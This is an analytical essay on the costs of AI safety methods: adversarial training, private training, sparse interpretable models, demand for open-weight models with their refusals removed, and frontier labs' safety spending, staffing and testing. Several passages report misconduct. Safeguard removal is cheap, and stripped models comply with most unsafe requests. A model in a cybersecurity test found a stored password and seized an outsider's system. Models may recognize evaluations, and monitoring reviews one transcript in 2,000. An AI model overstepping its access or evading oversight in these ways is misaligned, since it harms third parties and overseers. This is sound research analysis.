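The 2017 method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which reported 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack listed. A smaller network trained the same way reached only 79.4% on unaltered pictures, so network size already affected accuracy in 2017.

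Compared with the ordinary model in the table, the loss of accuracy has shrunk from nearly 8 points to about 1, and the combined networks show a small gain. Much of the burden has shifted from accuracy to computation. The most robust model used 300 million synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 supplies only 50,000 for training. The ordinary model is a weak baseline because it is a much smaller network. Ordinary classifiers first trained on large outside collections of photographs have passed 99% accuracy, and a developer who ignored robustness could use one. On RobustBench's harder CIFAR-100 task, which has 100 categories, the most robust model correctly classifies 75.2% of unaltered pictures and 42.7% under attack.

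Some defenses on the leaderboard gave up almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures but failed under attack. Three of them get between 89% and 94% of unaltered pictures right, but less than 0.3% of attacked ones. Defenses that come with a proof lose much more accuracy. For one small network, researchers could prove that no permitted change would fool it on 32% of pictures, but it got only 45% of unaltered pictures right. Christiano wanted security that researchers could support by argument as well as by experiment, and in this field meeting that standard has sacrificed far more accuracy than withstanding the known attacks.

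### Training with a guarantee of privacy

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains somebody's medical history. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used the following definition. Let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *d* and *d′* be two datasets that differ in a single example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

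$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta.$$

At ε = 2, adding one example can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

To get this guarantee, the developer changes how the model learns from each batch of examples. Each example has a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which it would move the parameters. The developer shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, which researchers call clipping, then adds random noise to the total. For a batch of *B* examples, the model learns from

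$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Limiting the gradients and adding noise both reduce accuracy. If an example's gradient is five times the limit, the model learns only a fifth as much from it. Unusual examples, from which the model could learn the most, tend to have large gradients. The noise then obscures what is left. On the simple task of reading handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues got 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

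Google used the method to train a whole language model, VaultGemma, released in September 2025. It has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open-weight model trained with this protection from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens.

This was so expensive because the noise required very large batches. Google set σ at about 0.61 and used batches of about 518,000 passages. Divided by the batch size, the noise on each parameter is roughly a millionth of *C*, and across a billion parameters its total length is about 4% of *C*. With a batch of 5,000 and the same σ, the total would be almost four times *C*. The average gradient can't be longer than *C*, so the model would mostly have learned noise.

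| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B (not private) | GPT-2, 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Continuing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| School science, easier questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| School science, harder questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

VaultGemma does little better than guessing on the harder science questions, which usually offer four choices. GPT-2's score in that row is surprisingly high and may not be comparable. In *VaultGemma*, Google's release announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the gap is closer to six years, which would be too large for a company racing its competitors to accept.

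Comparing models with the same number of parameters also understates how much capability private training gives up. Sinha and McKenna found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose. With such large batches, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 training steps. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took roughly 3,700 petaflop/s-days, about as much computation as the original training of GPT-3. The unaligned baseline is the model Google could have built with that much computation, which would surely have been much better than Gemma 3 1B.

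Test scores don't capture the whole loss either. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and had another model check each claim. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the real articles were written after its training. Private training seems to spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model makes things up when it hasn't learned a fact. In a small experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even those it saw 900 times.

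A developer can save money by applying the method only when fine-tuning a finished model on sensitive data, but this leaves the original training data unprotected. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this way on a set of articles whose subjects included new AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims about those products from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning lost most of that gain at ε = 16 (33.8%) and all of it at ε = 8 (31.6%).

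Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples and detected no memorized text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had repeated some. However, the privacy guarantee covers only a single passage, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the guarantee weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14, where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is more than a million. A bound that loose guarantees little privacy, though actual leakage may be far smaller than it allows.

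### Models that people can read

The method with the largest cost restricts the model's design. In an ordinary language model, nearly every unit connects to many others, and it is very hard to follow how the model reaches an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI in which most connections were missing. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

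They then tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it with everything else fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another records whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text.

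This kind of understanding lets researchers predict failures. Gao and colleagues found that one model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, and it did. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. On Leike's scale, that is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Christiano thought society might cope with a tax of 100%. Better software could reduce the extra computation, but Gao and colleagues expected that such models would probably never reach the frontier. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists the extra computation as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping models readable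 beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

OpenAI has also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. If this works on a larger scale, a developer could sell the ordinary model and use the sparse one to study it, perhaps only for important behaviors such as deception. The results are preliminary. Keeping a model's written reasoning readable may also make its answers worse than they could be, if a developer has to give up training that would improve the answers but make the reasoning harder to follow.

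### Who uses them

Public evidence about whether companies use these methods is limited, particularly for adversarial training, and companies have little reason to announce that they don't use a defense. The table gives the best reading of the available evidence.

| Method | Measured cost | Benefit | Use in products | Required by law or customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | About 1 to 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, with much more computation | Right on 44% to 74% of attacked pictures instead of none | Little sign of routine use | No law names it, though the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have suitable protection against such attacks |
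| Differentially private training | 3 to 29 points on seven tests for a 1B language model, with much more computation | A formal limit on what one passage can reveal, and no detected memorization | Rare for whole language models, but Google uses it for word prediction in its phone keyboard | Privacy laws protect personal data without naming this method, and some customers want help complying |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuits about 16 times smaller | No known product, only research | No |

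The costs are high, nobody insists on the method, and few products use it, as the conditional forecast predicts. Even Google gave research as its main reason for releasing VaultGemma, though Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page also advertises help with privacy compliance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise treats sparse models as a testbed for ideas about interpretability.

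The exceptions also fit the pattern fairly well. A phone keyboard needs only a small model, and Google can spread the noise over millions of users, so privacy reduces performance less there than in a general language model. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers presented tools for deploying privately fine-tuned models in the cloud, so they evidently expect some demand for private training when it is limited to fine-tuning. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and many lenders use simple scoring models whose decisions are easy to explain.

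### Other reasons for rare use

A company may leave out a safety method because it would gain little from it. For example, attackers have little to gain by altering the pixels in someone's holiday photographs, so defending against this brings little benefit. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that the amount of defense depended on whether an organization had faced threats or expected to become a target, as one would expect if companies weigh benefits against costs. Differential privacy also has cheaper partial substitutes, such as filtering personal details out of the training text. Newer Gemma models memorize less than older ones even without differential privacy.

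Many companies would find it hard to adopt adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organizations, found that ten relied on machine-learning services from suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company that rents a model usually has to accept whatever robustness the supplier provides.

The methods may also have worked too poorly to be worth using, whatever they cost. The most robust CIFAR-10 model still gets more than a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, even when the attacker makes only tiny changes to pixel values. A real attacker can rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that such defenses had not substantially improved security in practice because real deployments often violate their assumptions. If so, companies rejected defenses that worked poorly, which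 is little evidence of whether they would reject an effective but expensive one.

For weight-sparse models, the hundredfold increase in computation is enough by itself to explain why developers haven't adopted them. Hardly any product could survive such an increase, but this was obvious without the forecast. Adversarial training is poor evidence for the forecast. If lost accuracy had been the main obstacle, companies should have become much more interested as the loss fell from 8 points to 1, and there is little public sign that they did. Differential privacy is the strongest evidence of the three. It provides a real guarantee and has obvious uses in hospitals and banks, yet developers of leading language models have still not accepted a loss of several years' progress to provide it. However, filtering may be good enough for most customers, so even this case doesn't settle whether the forecast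 is right.

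## Demand for unrestricted models

The choices people make when they have an alternative help show how much they mind the effects of safety training. If most of them keep using a restricted model when an unrestricted one of similar quality is free, the restrictions can't bother them much. Test scores and refusal rates don't show this, because they only measure what the training does to the model.

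### Image generators

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike counted the restrictions on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a performance tax. OpenAI launched it in 2022 with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them.

He warned that this was only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free and modify it, while OpenAI sold images by the credit and kept a waiting list until September 2022. Midjourney also blocked some prompts, so people may have chosen it mainly for the look of its pictures. Restrictions may well have driven customers away from DALL·E 2, but we can't tell from this example how many left for that reason.

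### Modified models on Hugging Face

Open-weight language models allow a closer comparison. Some people download a model, remove its tendency to refuse requests, and publish the result as "uncensored". Both versions are then free on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and differ mainly in what they refuse.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, of models with their safeguards removed as of 9 September 2025. He identified them by keywords, including "roleplay", so a few may hold models whose safeguards were never removed. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads, excluding about a tenth of the repositories, which had no download figures. Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and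 the ordinary ones with 19.2%.

The modified models have many downloads, but probably a small part of the total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads. The modified models made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. Sokhansanj does not give their share of all downloads, and their share of models is a poor guide to it because downloads are concentrated in very few models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads.

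*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a cybercrime study by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), gives a much higher figure. It identified 11,598 models without safeguards, which averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the count includes models whose makers never added safeguards. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of the downloads, and seven of them are ordinary releases from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. Many people probably downloaded these without thinking about refusals.

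The number of modified models has grown quickly. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with one common type of modification in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that people published about 89 newly modified models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. That jump followed the release of a tool that automates the modification, so it is stronger evidence of increased supply than of increased demand.

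Programs that use these models are a better sign of demand. 10a Labs found about 30 new ones a month on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up before the tool appeared, when modified models were becoming easier to install. Most of the programs are obscure, though. The 1,643 that 10a Labs identified had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of "likes") in total, or roughly seven each.

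None of these figures measures the number of users. The same person may download a model again for each new computer, while a company that downloads it once can serve thousands of customers. Developers of open-weight models can't see what people ask the models.

### What people want them for

The best available data on the models' purposes come from their makers' descriptions. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for stated functions, and a model could have more than one.

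| Purpose in the maker's description | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |

The mix is different among programs on GitHub, where general chatbots make up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16%, document processing another 16%, and adult role-play and storytelling only about 6%. People who publish code are probably not typical of people who chat with a model at home. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious and said the rest could serve either lawful or harmful purposes. A language model made these judgments, and nobody checked them by hand.

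Much of this demand is for uses that are lawful in many countries, such as writing erotic fiction about adults. WYSU also mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Other uses are criminal. Lin and colleagues found that some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse material.

Some companies sell the lack of restrictions as a feature. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and others that it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned one of the uncensored models from a developer of modified models. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai charges \$0.20 per million input tokens for one unrestricted model and \$0.50 for another meant for role-play. These prices alone don't show whether customers would pay extra to avoid refusals, because they would have to be compared with the price of a restricted model of the same quality.

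Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid \$19.99 a month. Even if all 14,000 had paid, the app would have earned about \$280,000 a month, which is very little compared with the revenue of a leading AI company.

Businesses that rent models seem to have even less interest in unrestricted ones. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. This may also reflect caution by the hosts, who could face legal trouble or bad publicity.

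### Refusals or assistant training as a whole

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under \$200, whereas training a model of that size from scratch costs millions. People who dislike an open-weight assistant's refusals can therefore remove them and keep the rest of its training.

Anyone who objected to assistant training as a whole could more easily use the base model, which many developers also publish. Download figures for the two versions are hard to interpret. In Lin and colleagues' data, the first Mistral 7B base model had 20.0 million downloads and the matching assistant had 12.0 million, but a later version of the assistant had another 10.5 million.

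The base model appears more popular than its own assistant, but a person who downloads a base model may want a different assistant rather than a raw model. Developers also use base models to build their own assistants. One such assistant, Zephyr, was downloaded 6.9 million times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models derived from others by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of Hugging Face downloads.

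The modified models still follow instructions, including harmful ones, and only about 3% of their responses in Sokhansanj's test were errors or nonsense. The many chatbots on GitHub also need a model that answers the user. People who remove refusals evidently value the rest of assistant training, so the drawback they see comes from training for harmlessness. This fits the earlier result that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, since OpenAI had not yet trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests.

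Users of unrestricted models keep the part of assistant training that, by Christiano's definition, aligns the model with them. They have little reason to keep the part they remove, because it mostly protects the developer's reputation or other people who didn't choose the model.

Refusals seem too minor a problem to make most people who download open-weight models switch to an unrestricted model, even a free one. Some may not know that unrestricted models exist, and others may have chosen an ordinary model that seldom refuses. One of the five unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test complied with 39% of the unsafe requests.

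The figures may understate demand for unrestricted versions of the best models, because most of these models are closed and customers cannot modify them. WYSU, citing the International AI Safety Report, puts open-weight models less than a year behind. If a leading assistant often refuses a biologist's harmless questions, she may still prefer it to a weaker model that always answers. Her choice would show that the difference in ability matters more to her than the refusals, but the refusals may still hinder her work a great deal.

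### Making safeguards last

Refusals are a weak protection in an open-weight model if anyone can remove them so cheaply. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by accident, even when the data is harmless. It proposes a method that estimates the risk of each batch of training data and keeps the model closer to its original behavior when the risk is high. In tests on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples left the models complying with about 97% of harmful requests, and the new method reduced this to between 1% and 9%. However, the method works only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it, so it can help a company keep its safeguards but can't stop someone who wants to remove them.

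O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material. They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

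The researchers tested the models on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss on tests of everyday physics, reading or general knowledge outside biology. But they had deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and they warned that this might have effects that standard tests miss. Those effects seem most likely to appear in legitimate biological work.

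The filtering also withstood as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of biological-threat text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good training data. The relatively harmless dataset and tests they used had cost their makers over \$200,000.

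A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard made this harder, but no combination the researchers tried held up when someone both trained the model further and gave it the information. In other researchers' experiments, filtering did not reliably prevent toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any part of it.

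Their models were also well behind the leading ones and had no assistant training. Later evidence on model size is encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the excluded subject more in the larger models. *DETER* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that filtering individual tokens becomes more effective with scale. But neither result shows that a larger model would resist retraining for longer.

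If filtering works in larger models, most users should lose very little, because it targets a narrow body of scientific knowledge and much of the demand for unrestricted models is for fiction, sexual content and general conversation. Specialists would lose the most, because they couldn't easily restore what the model had never learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a possible solution. Its method concentrates the sensitive knowledge in one part of the model during training, so that the developer can keep a full version for trusted users and delete that part from the version it releases. The researchers tested it by removing Spanish, or the biology in Wikipedia, and have not shown that it works for dangerous knowledge.

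## Spending, staff and testing time at frontier developers

Refusals mainly burden users. The developer supplies the money, computation, staff and time for the alignment work itself. Figures on that work don't directly measure the alignment tax, because a frontier developer (a company training the most capable AI models of its time) also chooses how much of the work to do. Spending may be low because alignment is cheap or because the company neglects it, and high because the problem is hard or because the company is thorough.

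Suppose that meeting some standard of safety would take a share *N* of a company's resources, and that the company does a fraction *k* of the necessary work. Its spending is then

$$S = kN.$$

An outsider who knows only *S* can't work out the other two. A company that spends 6% may need to spend only 6% and be doing all of the necessary work, or it may need to spend 60% and be doing a tenth of it. Evidence about *k* has to come from sources other than the budget, such as managers refusing a safety team's requests or independent reviewers finding gaps in its work.

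### Money and computation

Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 doesn't show what share a later model should need. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he noted that a larger model justifies a larger alignment team even if aligning it is no harder, so spending can rise simply because a model is more valuable. If a company instead kept its alignment spending fixed while its other costs grew a hundredfold, the share would fall from 5% to 20% down to 0.05% to 0.2%, however well or badly aligned the later models were.

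The largest public commitment came from OpenAI in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computation it had secured so far. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough that OpenAI could still train frontier models. He did not know how much the team would need, and thought it might be much less or much more, so the 20% is not an estimate of *N*.

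OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computation, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth.

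daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2% of computation. On the most generous reading of the pledge, that would have been on schedule for the first year. But the last year, when most of the computation would have arrived, never came.

The refusals are more informative than the percentage. OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra processors between quarterly budgets, and Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. This suggests that low spending did not reflect a lack of useful work. The evidence isn't conclusive, since most research teams at an AI company would like more processors, and the sources did not say how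 often OpenAI refused its other teams. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its leaders said publicly that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each new model, and they emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computation it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as part of that work. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it had classified work that advanced safety and capability equally under capability. Business Today's *Anthropic says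 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that safety research also tends to need less computation than large training runs, and that some of it depends more on human expertise.

Most reports say that safety's share was higher, about 12%, within the research that AI systems carried out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as the share of all research computation that went to AI-driven work, so it is uncertain what the 12% measures.

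The 6% is hard to convert into dollars because Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share offering did not disclose spending on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company spent \$8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was \$16.3 billion. If all of that spending had gone to research, and July's share had applied throughout, computation for safety would have cost about \$540 million, or 3% of revenue. The real amount was probably lower, since much of the computation served customers, but the estimate leaves out salaries and any safety work that Anthropic counted as capability work.

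Anthropic also had reason to make its safety effort look large to the public and its cost look small to investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the final prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but also said it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems. If it does, part of the spending is an ordinary investment, and the net cost of safety is less than the amount spent.

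Some useful safety work is very cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for a total of 800 hours. They used roughly \$18,000 of computation and closed 97% of the performance gap the project measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A company could easily afford many such projects. But these agents had a score to track their progress, and the hardest alignment problems have no reliable score.

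An outside review can find work inadequate regardless of what it cost. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's case that its models posed little danger through automated AI research, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion. It criticized the sample size, framing and wording of a survey on how people used the model, and found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. Anthropic could probably fix several of these faults without spending much, so they are poor evidence that the work is expensive.

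### Staff

The number of safety researchers at a developer depends heavily on who is counted. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 20 members when Filan interviewed Leike in 2023, and about 25 when the company disbanded it. Leike doubted that the team would ever pass 100, because he planned to use AI systems for most of the research. OpenAI's earlier alignment team had also worked on the company's models of the time, including GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a major product, other teams took over that work, and Leike thought it involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds.

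OpenAI therefore had either about 20 alignment staff or several times that number, depending on who is counted. Counting only people with "alignment" in their team's name leaves out most of those who trained the models to do what users wanted, which is alignment by Christiano's definition. The larger count includes them, but many are people whom a company indifferent to alignment would have hired to improve its product. Leike said that RLHF had made models much more commercially valuable, which made such research more attractive to fund. The smaller count is closer to the number working on problems that customers do not yet pay anyone to solve.

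Departures are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI around the time Leike and Sutskever resigned, including co-founder John Schulman. These were serious losses for a group of that size. But Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so the industry as a whole lost fewer alignment researchers than OpenAI did.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was close to 3% of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi. The move took those engineers off product work but added nobody to alignment research itself. Counting them as "safety staff" would suggest a large increase in alignment work that may not have happened.

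Automation makes headcounts even less informative. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This resembles Christiano's proposal to keep oversight affordable by reserving careful review for a small share of cases. That share may be enough if the automated review picks the right transcripts, but it would be far too small if dangerous behavior looks ordinary to the monitor. We can't tell which is true from the number of reviewers.

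### Testing time

By the end of 2022, OpenAI had cut assistant training from nine months to three. This is good evidence that the cost was falling, because the shorter process still produced a model that Leike considered pretty good.

The later reduction in safety testing is more ambiguous. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, while OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newer models. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests. Automation plausibly saved a great deal of time, especially where a new model resembled its predecessor. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A week of testing would miss such capabilities unless the tests had become much better at detecting them.

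The number of days spent on automated testing is a poor measure of how much was done, because a company with enough processors can run thousands of sessions at once. Anthropic's behavioral audit of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 comprised 3,200 sessions. A more useful record would give the number and length of the sessions, how close the tested version was to the released one, and whether the testers had time to investigate unexpected results.

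Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni reported. On such a schedule, a company that tested each model for six months would have to test several models at once, and it would release each one months later than a rival that spent less time on testing. Longer testing would also leave some problems unsolved. Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognize its evaluations, which limits what it can learn from them.

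Uncertain results can make testing much more expensive. Leike imagined a company with a model that is probably aligned and could earn a billion dollars a week. A few experts are still worried, so the company waits a week while they run more tests. The results are inconclusive, and the experts ask for more time. The delay would cost \$1 billion if a test settled the question in a week, but \$10 billion if the evidence stayed inconclusive for ten weeks. The company might then release the model without resolving the doubt. Leike proposed getting much better at measuring how aligned a system is.

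### Counting security, misuse and alignment apart

The table collects the main figures. "Self-reported" means that the number came from the company or from an employee speaking publicly about its work.

| Company and date | What the figure covers | Amount | Self-reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Development of InstructGPT, compared with GPT-3's development cost | 5–20% | Yes, a rough guess |
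| OpenAI, 2023 | Computation promised to Superalignment, out of all computation secured by July 2023 | 20% | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Computation that Superalignment received | 1–2% | No, press report |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Computation for safety, out of all computation for AI research and development | About 6% | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Superalignment staff | About 20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Superalignment staff when the team closed | About 25 | No, press report |
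| Anthropic, August 2026 | Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Time to turn a base model into an assistant | 9 months, later 3 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Testing of GPT-4 | 6 months | No, press report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Testing of newer models | Days | No, press report |

Even the percentages have different denominators, and several of the figures mix different kinds of work. Security, for example, keeps outsiders from stealing a model or breaking into the company's systems. A developer with no interest in alignment would still want it, because a stolen model is a commercial loss. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a training run for more than a month to protect its models from theft. The unaligned baseline would include much of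 that delay too.

Misuse testing examines what harm a person could do with a model's help. Blocking that help protects other people but, by Christiano's definition, does not align the model with its user. A company that solved alignment cheaply could therefore still need a large budget for misuse.

One incident can involve more than one of these problems. Hindustan Times reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a testing partner had left internet access switched on. Switching it off is ordinary security work and would have cost almost nothing. But one model, given an impossible task, also found a stored password and used it to take control of an outsider's system. Training a model not to do that is alignment work, and we can't infer its cost from the cost of switching off internet access.

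Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to the company's internal data so they can monitor figures such as its compute allocation. The evaluators would learn more about whether alignment needs few resources or is neglected if they also recorded what each safety team requested and was refused.

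## What developers did when safety was expensive

The conditional forecast is that developers will drop a costly safety measure if nothing enforces its use. In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each rewrote a safety policy to let itself drop expensive promises if a rival was careless, which largely fits the forecast. Later in 2026, both companies stopped valuable work because of safety problems, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell. These later decisions fit the forecast badly, though the companies may have had motives other than safety.

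### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, is its policy on models that could cause severe harm. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level.

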